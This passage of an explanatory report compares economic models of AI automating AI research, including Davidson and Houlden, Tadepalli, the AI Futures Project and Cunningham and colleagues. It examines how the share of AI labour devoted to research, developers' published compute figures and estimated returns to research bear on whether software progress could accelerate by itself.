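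| Distance to the ceiling on software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They based r mainly on the history of computer vision, with several adjustments. Their estimate of the ceiling involves more guesswork. They suppose that training ASARA takes about 10^28 FLOP, whereas a human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that training efficiency could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning algorithms that evolution could not have produced.

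Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. With the other inputs also at their medians, the second is about 3% shorter. But r falls steadily from 1.2 as software approaches the ceiling. Once r drops below 1, about a sixth of the way there in orders of magnitude, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

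Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random inputs and measured the results in years of AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. They attribute half of that progress to growing computing power, which the simulation holds fixed, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57% of runs and into four months in 41%. At least ten years fit into one year in 18% of runs and into four months in 12%. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of fitting at least ten years into one rises to 32%, probably because this variant also uses more optimistic inputs. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously.

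The same results can be reread for a smaller research share. Halving the starting speed in this model makes the whole process take twice as long and changes nothing else. If a smaller share cut the pace to a third, whatever took four months would take a year. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one would then fall from 57% to 41%, and the chance of fitting in ten years from 18% to 12%. Slowing progress that much would take a large cut. With the median response to parallel labour, research would have to make do with about a 39th of its AI labour. (These figures are arithmetic on the published results.)

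All of this requires the share to stay constant as software improves. Suppose a regulator allowed a fixed number of AI researchers instead of a fixed fraction of AI labour. The share would then fall as fast as the software level rose, research labour would stop growing, and there would be no loop left. There are cases in between. If the share falls by θ% whenever the software level rises by 1%, research labour rises by only (1 − θ)%, and progress accelerates only if:

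r > 1 / (1 − θ)

With θ = 0.2 the threshold is 1.25, just above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. This condition follows from the basic equation but does not appear in their paper. A share that shrinks over time can therefore stop an acceleration that a small, constant share would only delay.

### Coders, experiments and judgement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates writing code from deciding what is worth trying, rather than combining them into a single quantity of research labour. It forecasts when AI will reach milestones ranging from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group now expects full coding automation about three to five years later than it did in its AI 2027 forecast, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. Because the model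 allows computing power to grow, it does not isolate software progress as Davidson and Houlden's model does.

Coding labour and experiment compute combine into what the group calls experiment throughput, with diminishing returns to each. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much, because many coders working in parallel each get less done, and ten times as much experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The two can only partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.

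The model represents the research share as the computing power that runs automated coders, which is separate from experiment compute. This makes the share explicit, at least as a quantity of computing power, but the modeller appears to set that quantity by assumption rather than derive it from the model.

An example shows how much it matters. Suppose coding and experiments start with equal weight, experiment compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies coding labour by 100. Experiment throughput rises to about 2.9 times its old level. If AI multiplied coding labour by only 10, throughput would still rise to 1.7 times. A tenfold cut in coding labour therefore reduces throughput by about 39%. The smaller workforce also gains slightly more from each further improvement, because coding is then scarcer. One per cent more coding labour raises throughput by 0.23% instead of 0.21%. (The equal weights are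 an assumption for illustration, and the rest is arithmetic.)

The model treats research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run, as a separate component. The group assumes that a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, but running more copies of a system doesn't improve it. A cap on the research share would therefore reduce the number of coders without making the remaining ones choose worse experiments. It would slow improvements in taste only indirectly, by slowing the software progress that produces better systems.

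METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a simpler model based on this one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It uses deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Most simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Much of that growth comes from extra chips, so the figures are weak evidence of how far software could improve on a fixed supply. METR suspects that existing trends would lead to extremely powerful AI even without the full coding automation and superhuman research taste that the AI Futures Project expects.

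### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli keeps human researchers in the model permanently. Their number is fixed, and so is the stock of inference compute, Z, that runs the automated researchers. In the notation of the basic equation, Z is sK, so the share again appears as an amount fixed by assumption. The developer assigns people and chips to research tasks in the most productive way but does not choose Z. Tadepalli leaves to future work how compute is divided among running AI researchers, experiments and training.

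Tadepalli's model is distinctive because better software helps research in two ways. Efficiency improvements yield more work per chip on tasks that AI can already do, and capability improvements let AI do tasks that only people could do before. His distinction between them is unusual. If an AI starts writing better code at the same cost, he counts this as an efficiency improvement because AI could already do the task, though most people would say the AI had become more capable.

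Research needs improvements in both efficiency and capability, because each runs into a limit that only the other can lift. Efficiency gains make AI labour cheaper, but without progress in capability, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits total output. With the elasticity of 0.61 from the earlier example, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above 5.9 times what the human staff would produce alone. The limit rises to about 35 times when AI can do three quarters of the tasks and to about 370 times when it can do 90%.

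If AI capability improves while the amount of AI labour stays fixed at nine researcher-equivalents per human, total research output can never exceed ten times that of the human staff, even if AI learns to do nearly every task. This is because there are only ten researchers' worth of labour for each human, and new capabilities spread the same AI labour over more tasks without adding to it.

To state the conditions, Tadepalli uses two rates. When the software level rises by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η%, and the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress eventually accelerates by itself only if both of these hold:

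λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first line is the efficiency condition, the basic model's comparison between extra labour and harder problems. The second is the capability condition. It is easier to meet when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is close to 1, because a shortage of human work on some tasks then slows progress less. If only one condition holds, growth eventually slows because the other is not met.

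Neither condition contains Z, just as sK does not change the exponent in the basic equation. With half the stock, a 1% improvement in software still raises AI labour by η%, and acceleration depends on that percentage, not on the size of the workforce.

The size of the stock can still affect speed. If efficiency is the tighter limit, research output eventually grows in step with AI labour, and halving Z slows progress by about a third when λ is 0.6. If capability is the tighter limit, AI labour eventually becomes so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research, and Z has no lasting effect on speed either. This follows from Tadepalli's proof, though he doesn't discuss what it means for the research share.

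The conditions describe how growth eventually behaves, once software is very advanced. At any given time, a smaller stock means AI does less of the research and acceleration starts later. In the mixed form of the basic equation, a developer with a tenth of the research share needs software ten times better to reach the same automation share. A cap could therefore delay acceleration for years even if both conditions hold.

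Tadepalli also estimated whether the two conditions hold. He expresses each as a rate of return that has to exceed 1, using growth in efficiency, in research staff and in the length of task that AI can complete. He gets 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and historical. The firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

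This leads him to a different policy from capping the research share. In the model, a policymaker could prevent an explosion by holding efficiency returns at or below 1, which means lowering them by about 6% from his baseline estimate. Capping Z would not do this, since it leaves both returns unchanged. The 6% figure is uncertain, however, because the 95% interval for efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the top of that range, a policymaker would have to lower them by 60%.

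Tadepalli lists two omissions that matter for comparisons with the other models. The model leaves out experiment compute. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

### The loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid committing to a full equation for how people, AI and experiments combine. They follow one trip round the loop and ask how strongly each step responds to the one before. An elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Software progress sustains its own acceleration if:

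return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. In the basic model, doubling the software level doubles research labour, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. In practice, better software raises AI capability, but people, computing power and experiments limit how much that capability raises research effort.

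They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index works like a logarithm, so each additional point multiplies capability by about 2.7. They estimate the response of capability to software at 6.5 on this scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The remaining term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

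For this remaining term they derive a formula:

response of research effort to capability = γ × S_K

S_K is the fraction of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers. γ measures how useful better AI systems are compared with more of them. Estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain on the index is as useful as running about 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

A firm that spends its research budget well will move money between staff, experiments and inference until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes. If inference then takes 20% of the budget, 1% more AI labour yields 0.2% more research effort. If firms do spend this way, the spending share can stand in the formula for how much research depends on AI labour, which would otherwise be very hard to measure.

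The threshold and the range for γ determine the minimum spending share. Inference must take up at least half of research spending if γ is 0.3 (0.15/0.3), and all of it if γ is 0.15 (0.15/0.15), which would leave nothing for staff or experiments. Cunningham and colleagues do not publish this calculation, but it uses their figures. If the return to research were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and the minimum spending share would be between a quarter and a half, depending on γ.

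S_K, research agents' share of research spending, differs from the research share. The earlier firm uses 45 units of computing power for experiments, 10 for research agents and 40 for customers. If its researchers' salaries cost as much as another 20 units, research agents account for 10 of 75 units of research spending, so S_K is 13%. This excludes final training, which Cunningham and colleagues treat separately. With γ = 0.3, research effort's response to capability is 0.04, about a quarter of the threshold. If the firm doubles its service to customers, its research share falls from 20% to 11%, as before, but S_K and the calculated strength of the loop don't change.

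This also explains why a share can affect the threshold here but not in the other models. S_K represents how important AI labour is to research relative to the other inputs. Davidson and Houlden's equation has a similar quantity, a fixed weight of 0.5 on cognitive labour. A law that forced down spending on inference would not reduce AI labour's importance in proportion, because the formula applies only when the firm chooses its spending freely.

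Cunningham and colleagues also made an estimate that uses neither γ nor S_K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

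The paper describes this calculation as rough, and it has errors in both directions. The paper considers the self-reported fourfold gain very likely too high. That gain also covers only the work of human staff, which is one part of what research requires, so the gain in total research effort is probably smaller. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The 16 points are also measured up to one model, while the survey was about another. The threshold is uncertain too, since with a return to research of 2, the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

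The two methods also seem to conflict. If the response were 9% per point, the formula would put inference at 29% to 58% of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think its share is probably still low compared with staff and experiments. The fourfold figure may be too high, or γ may be too low, since the estimates behind γ are old and combine two studies of different tasks and models. Firms may also be underspending on research inference. Spending data would help decide between these explanations.

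Even past the threshold, the acceleration may not last, because the responses can weaken. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI research quickly solves the problems it is good at and then slows down.

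The table compares how the models treat the share. "Threshold" means the condition for progress to accelerate by itself.

| Model | Where the share enters | How it is treated | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, toy model | All AI labour does research | Fixed at 100% by assumption | Speed only |
| Davidson and Houlden | In the constant d, and so in the starting speed | Hidden in a constant | Speed only, as long as the share is constant |
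| AI Futures Project | Computing power that runs automated coders | Explicit as an amount, apparently set in advance | Speed, and slightly the strength of the loop |
| Tadepalli | Stock of inference compute for research, Z | Explicit as an amount, fixed by assumption | Speed if efficiency is the tighter limit; when acceleration starts, but not the eventual threshold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Inference's share of research spending, S_K, which differs from s | Explicit, but without data | Both: the amount of inference affects speed, and S_K measures whether the loop passes the threshold |

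## What is known about the present share

To set a starting value for the research share, s, a modeller needs to know how much AI labour a developer puts into improving AI and how much it runs in total, including work for customers. In 2026 developers published a good deal about the first quantity, mostly as growth rates. Modellers still rely on outside estimates for the second.

### How developers split their computing power

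Final training runs took an estimated 10% or so of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and this share seems to be typical. Cunningham and colleagues cite Denain and Wu, who found similar ratios for Chinese companies in work published by Epoch AI in March 2026. They also cite a similar result for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

These ratios are of little use for estimating s, because they leave out customers and have no separate entry for running research agents. The missing entry mattered less in 2024, when there were few agents to run. As late as August 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's token use, according to company figures quoted by Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering.

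OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the 9 July post that launched a new family of models, reports a 100-fold rise in internal coding inference as a share of research compute. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If experiments and training still took at least half of research compute in July, it started at 0.5% or less. The 100-fold figure doesn't set a lower limit on the share.

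The missing level makes a large difference to s. Take the earlier firm with 60 units of research compute and 40 units for customers. If coding inference went from 0.001% of research compute to 0.1%, research agents would now use about 0.15% of the firm's inference compute. If it went from 0.1% to 10%, they would use 13%. (This is arithmetic on assumed numbers, and it counts all internal coding inference as research.)

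OpenAI also reported that internal agentic token usage had grown about 22-fold over the same period. Unless its research compute shrank, the computing power behind internal coding inference grew at least 100-fold. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but agents may have moved to larger models that need more computing power per token, or coding may have grown much faster than other agentic work. A share of tokens could therefore differ from a share of computing power by a factor of four or five, so a modeller has to pick one measure and use it throughout.

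The Decoder's press report on the launch, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, describes the 100-fold rise as a share of compute, omitting the word "research". Read that way, the denominator would include customers' use, and the figure would be much closer to a rise in s itself.

Internal use has also grown quickly outside research. In figures quoted by Latent Space, median use in OpenAI's research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Even the amount of coding is a poor measure of research, because over a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

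### A rough starting value

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) is more useful because some of its figures are levels. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

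OpenAI did not publish a total or a share of compute, but a modeller can get from these figures to a rough value of s:

1. Estimate average spending. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940. If spending follows a lognormal curve, as very unequal quantities often do, the two published figures imply an average of about $3,800.
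2. Multiply by the number of researchers. With 2,000 of them, the number assumed in earlier examples, the organisation uses between $1.9 million and $7.5 million of inference a day.
3. Convert the money into tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, cost $30 per million output tokens, so these sums would buy about 63 billion to 250 billion tokens.
4. Divide by the total. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, which makes the research share 0.6% to 2.5%.

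This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of researchers is a guess, and OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. Cheaper models would give more tokens for the same money. The 10 trillion is an order-of-magnitude estimate of what the company's chips could generate, and they may generate less in practice.

The agents' running time gives a much lower estimate. With 2,000 researchers, OpenAI would have about 6,200 agent-workdays every working day. At 500,000 tokens per agent-workday, the rate Chan and colleagues use, that is 3.1 billion tokens a day, or 0.03% of the total.

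The two answers differ by a factor of 20 to 80 because OpenAI's spending is roughly $300 to $1,200 per agent-workday, enough for 10 million to 40 million output tokens. Some of that money pays for input, since an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier results as it works. But reading input takes computing power too, so spending is probably the better guide to research's share of inference compute. A modeller could reasonably start at 1% and also try 0.1% and 10%. Even with the narrower range of 0.6% to 2.5%, it is unclear whether a 1% cap would have any effect today.

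The starting value also needs a date, because the share probably was not constant in 2026, although most models of software progress hold it constant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI's total inference changed little over the summer, research's share of it by value roughly quadrupled in under three months. Part of that increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

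### Why the automation share is no substitute

Developers publish the share of their work that AI does more often than anything resembling s, the share of AI labour spent on improving AI. Anthropic's figure for research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's president said that AI writes 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

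None of these percentages counts work for customers, so getting from an automation share to s requires the total amount of AI labour. In the mixed form of the basic equation, with H human researchers and an automation share of a, the AI labour in research is:

sKA = H × a / (1 − a)

If Anthropic had 2,000 human researchers and 26% were AI's share of research labour, AI would be doing the work of about 700 more. If all of the company's AI labour added up to 7,000 researcher-equivalents, s would be 10%. If it added up to 2 million, s would be 0.035%. (The staff and the totals are assumed numbers.)

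The automation share can rise while s stays constant. Raising the automation share from 1% to 26% takes about 35 times as much AI research labour per human researcher. A developer could achieve this by making s 35 times as large, or by keeping s constant while better models and more chips make its total AI labour 35 times as large.

A count of the agents running inside a company has a similar weakness. One agent may work for a minute and another all night, and some of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at once. Estimating the share would also require each agent's running time and computing power, and the total for customers.

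| Published figure | Denominator | What is missing for s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: 10% for final training runs | Research and development compute | Research inference and customers |
| OpenAI, July 2026: coding inference up 100-fold in six months | Research compute | The level, non-research coding and customers |
| OpenAI, August 2026: 3.1 agent-workdays | One human workday in the research organisation | Computing power per agent and customers |
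| OpenAI, August 2026: more than $600 a day | One researcher, the median | The average, the number of researchers and customers |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 26% of work | The company's research and development work | Total AI labour |
| Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% of code | The company's approved code | Total AI labour |

### What a given share would buy

The number of researcher-equivalents working on AI would be the potential AI workforce multiplied by the research share. Chan and colleagues estimate that workforce at 20 million researcher-equivalents, assuming 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. Their range is 2 million, at 5 million tokens per researcher-day, to 200 million, at 50,000 tokens.

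| Research share | Low estimate (2 million in total) | Central estimate (20 million) | High estimate (200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. A 0.1% share would add about as many AI researchers as one of these companies has human ones at the low estimate, and around a hundred times as many at the high estimate. A 1% share at the low estimate gives the same 20,000 researchers as a 0.1% share at the central estimate, so a cap written as a percentage could allow very different amounts of research depending on which estimate is right.

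All the numbers in the table assume expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI's spending is a reason to doubt the central estimate. If an agent-workday takes 10 million tokens, the same 10 trillion tokens would support only 1 million agents, fewer than the low estimate. A 1% share would then be 10,000 agents, and they would not be experts. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months before the September post needed at least one human intervention.

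Running costs may not stay a problem for long, though. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of the fall comes from better hardware, but much is from software. An expert-level system that was ten times too expensive at first could therefore match the central estimate within about a year.

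### What a developer would have to report

An outsider could calculate s if a developer reported how much inference compute its research agents use, how much everything else uses, how much work each model does per unit of compute, and what it counts as research. The work done per unit matters when researchers use better models than customers do. For example, if research agents use 10 units of inference compute and customers use 40, research has 20% of the compute. If the researchers' model also does 1.5 times as much work per unit, research has 27% of the AI labour (15 of 55).

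Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, two of which concern money and computing power. One is the distribution of compute across research activities, which they expect to shift towards internal inference as automation advances. They think companies could track this relatively easily, though companies would first need systems for classifying how they use their compute. The other is the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all research and development spending.

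Neither metric would be enough to calculate s. The distribution of compute covers only research, so the calculation would also need the inference that serves customers. The capital share combines spending on experiments with spending on research agents. If the earlier firm spends the equivalent of 60 units on research compute and 20 on salaries, its capital share is 75%. Moving 10 units from experiments to agents would double the agents' computing power but leave the capital share at 75%.

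Other requests for data have the same gap. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standard reporting rules. They point out that estimating the returns to research requires data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those three numbers would give S_K, the spending share in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, but not s. Cunningham and colleagues ask for detailed data on inference spending "across domains and over time", which would give an approximate s if customer service were one of the domains.

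Companies may not want to publish how much computing power their customers use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report the compute distribution to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate would suit a model of the whole industry, but it would hide a single company that put most of its AI labour into research.

According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws and codes either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies report data voluntarily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists resources used among the metrics Anthropic has reported, but notes that the company has not proposed any threshold at which these metrics would trigger limits.

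### How relabelling could distort the figure

The classification rule is the easiest part to get wrong or exploit. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes work that could be counted as improving AI or as other work. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the production kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on the chips. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts tokens for the main model to check, which made token generation over 15% more efficient.

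OpenAI published this work under "Engineering", and a company could honestly classify it as product work, but it raises the software level, A, in the basic equation. A 20% cut in serving costs lets the same budget serve 25% more output, and the savings also apply to research agents if they run on the same code. A definition of research that excluded such work would omit part of the feedback loop.

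How a developer classifies work can greatly change its reported share. Suppose its research agents use 10 of its 50 units of inference compute, and 4 of those 10 go to making models cheaper to run. If the developer counts those 4 as product engineering, its reported share falls from 20% to 12%, although the agents do the same work. Counting inference as training, for example when a model writes practice problems for its successor, would have a similar effect. A company that wanted to impress investors could raise its reported share by counting its lawyers' agents as research.

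Real shifts can also mislead if the categories are narrow. In August, after OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only the restricted model would have inferred a steep cut in research activity. A measure of s that covered only the newest model or only the research department could mislead in the same way.

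OpenAI has shown that agents' work can be classified by purpose. It sorted the coding-agent tokens of its research organisation into six phases of AI development, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. To measure s, the company would have to apply a similar classifier to agents in every department and add the tokens it generates for customers. An outside auditor could check the total against OpenAI's chips and electricity use, but would have to read samples of the agents' logs to check the labels.

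## Estimates of the returns to research

In most of the models, software progress can accelerate by itself only if the returns to research, r, exceed a threshold near 1. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 and Cunningham and colleagues' round figure of 1 are so close to that threshold that a modest error in either could reverse the conclusion. Nobody can yet observe AI improving AI without people, so researchers look at how much software improved as human research effort grew, and assume that the same relation between effort and progress would hold for AI researchers.

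### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

In Jones's equation, more research effort raises the growth rate of software, and a higher software level lowers it. Growth stays constant when the two effects cancel:

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of software

Rearranging gives:

r = λ / β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

So anyone who knows the two growth rates can calculate r without knowing λ or β. If a field's research effort doubles every year while its software doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5.

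λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 fits the same history as well as λ = 1.2 with β = 0.8. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to see what happened when research effort suddenly jumped. If a field doubled its staff overnight, the pace of discovery would rise to about 1.5 times its old level with λ = 0.6, and to 2.3 times with λ = 1.2. Detecting this change in pace requires a detailed record of software quality over time. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that most fields of AI have only a single average growth rate. Computer chess is an exception because chess programs have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results.

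The value of r also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for training, and a developer can use it to get AI systems that do four times as much research on the same chips. Training efficiency has then doubled once, but AI labour has doubled twice, so r is twice as high when measured by AI labour. The feedback loop depends on AI labour, but most of the data are on training efficiency.

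### An example from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill work through an estimate for OpenAI between late 2022 and 2025. They use continuous growth rates, in which 0.69 means doubling in a year:

- The efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, which is a tripling every year.
- OpenAI's staff grew at about 0.85, or 2.3 times a year.
- OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at about 1.3, or 3.7 times a year.

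If staff were the only research input, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.29. But OpenAI's researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, so Ho and Whitfill weight each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity, raises that share to about 75%, and they use 67%. With that weight, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

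The same software data from the same company therefore give an r above or below 1, depending on whether computing power counts as an input. Neither figure applies directly to a software intelligence explosion, in which computing power stays fixed and only the labour part of research effort grows. If labour has a weight of 0.33, the relevant r is about a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill reduce all their estimates in the same way, and every central value falls below 1. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a reduction of this kind, so it should be compared with 0.32.

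### What the historical studies found

Epoch AI researchers developed the usual method in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). They start from wide ranges of possible values for λ and β, and use Bayesian inference to give more weight to the combinations that would have produced the observed growth. The data narrow down the ratio of λ and β much more than the value of either one.

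Eth and Davidson relied on this work for most of their evidence. The central estimate for computer vision, which used the number of researchers as a measure of research effort, was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave vision more weight because it is closer to frontier AI. Chess is less close, but its progress is much better documented, and it is the only field in the group with a central estimate below 1.

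They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7% a year. These rates put r near 4, though they advise treating this figure with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these data leave out. Better fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that let models think faster combine with better training algorithms, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess was then an r of about 1 to 4, which they halved to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The value would be near the bottom of that range if progress needs large experiments, and near the top if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot.

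The adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the difference between the lowest and highest plausible readings of the original vision data. The range they leave is also very wide in practical terms. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.5, the next two take two months and four months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity after about three and a half months. (This is arithmetic that ignores duplicated work.)

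Ho and Whitfill repeated the analysis with newer data. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of scientific publications, that were labelled with both "deep learning" and a particular field. Counting papers rather than people gives more weight to researchers who publish more. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning are between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its interval is the only one in the table below that lies entirely above 1.

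| Work | Field or data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
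| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, with fixed hardware | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with scarce experiments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Several of the estimates in the table use the same vision data, and Tadepalli's staff growth rate comes partly from Ho and Whitfill. Because the estimates are not fully independent, their agreement around 1 to 2 is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate measurements would be.

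### Estimates of λ above 1

Ho and Whitfill mention in a footnote that earlier estimates put λ, the exponent on research input, above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They call this unrealistic, and it contradicts the usual assumption that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli, for example, rules out values above 1 from the start.

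One explanation is that the data hardly constrain λ. If steady growth fixes only the ratio of λ to β, raising both in proportion does not worsen the fit to the historical data. The estimate of λ then mostly reflects the range of values the researcher allowed.

Leaving out computing power could also explain a high estimate of λ. Suppose the true λ is 0.8 and research effort combines staff and compute with the weights from the OpenAI example. Staff grew at 0.85 but research effort grew at 1.15, so a researcher who counted only staff would credit people with progress that came from extra compute. The apparent λ would be 0.8 × 1.15 / 0.85, or 1.08. The same mistake raises r by about 35%. Measuring research effort by counting papers would have a similar effect if the count grew more slowly than real effort.

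Finally, λ might really have been above 1 for a while. A small field can gain from growth when researchers start to specialise, share tools and build on each other's code. But a field that gained this way from growing from a hundred people to a thousand wouldn't necessarily do so again from growing to a million, so a past λ above 1 would be a poor reason to use one for a huge AI workforce.

Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is reasonably reliable even though its parts are not. That helps with the question of whether progress accelerates, but not with how quickly. Take r = 1.4 and software that initially triples every year. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about two years. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, it takes almost five. (Both cases are arithmetic on assumed values.)

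Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation. That timetable depends on more than r, so the 1.5 years is less certain than the range for r suggests. A modeller could reasonably take r from the historical studies, choose λ separately from evidence on parallel work, and set β to λ/r. The choice of λ also matters for a cap, because it determines how much a smaller research workforce slows progress.

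### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper has the most detailed recent estimates. His model separates efficiency from capability, so he calculates a return to research for each, as a ratio of growth rates.

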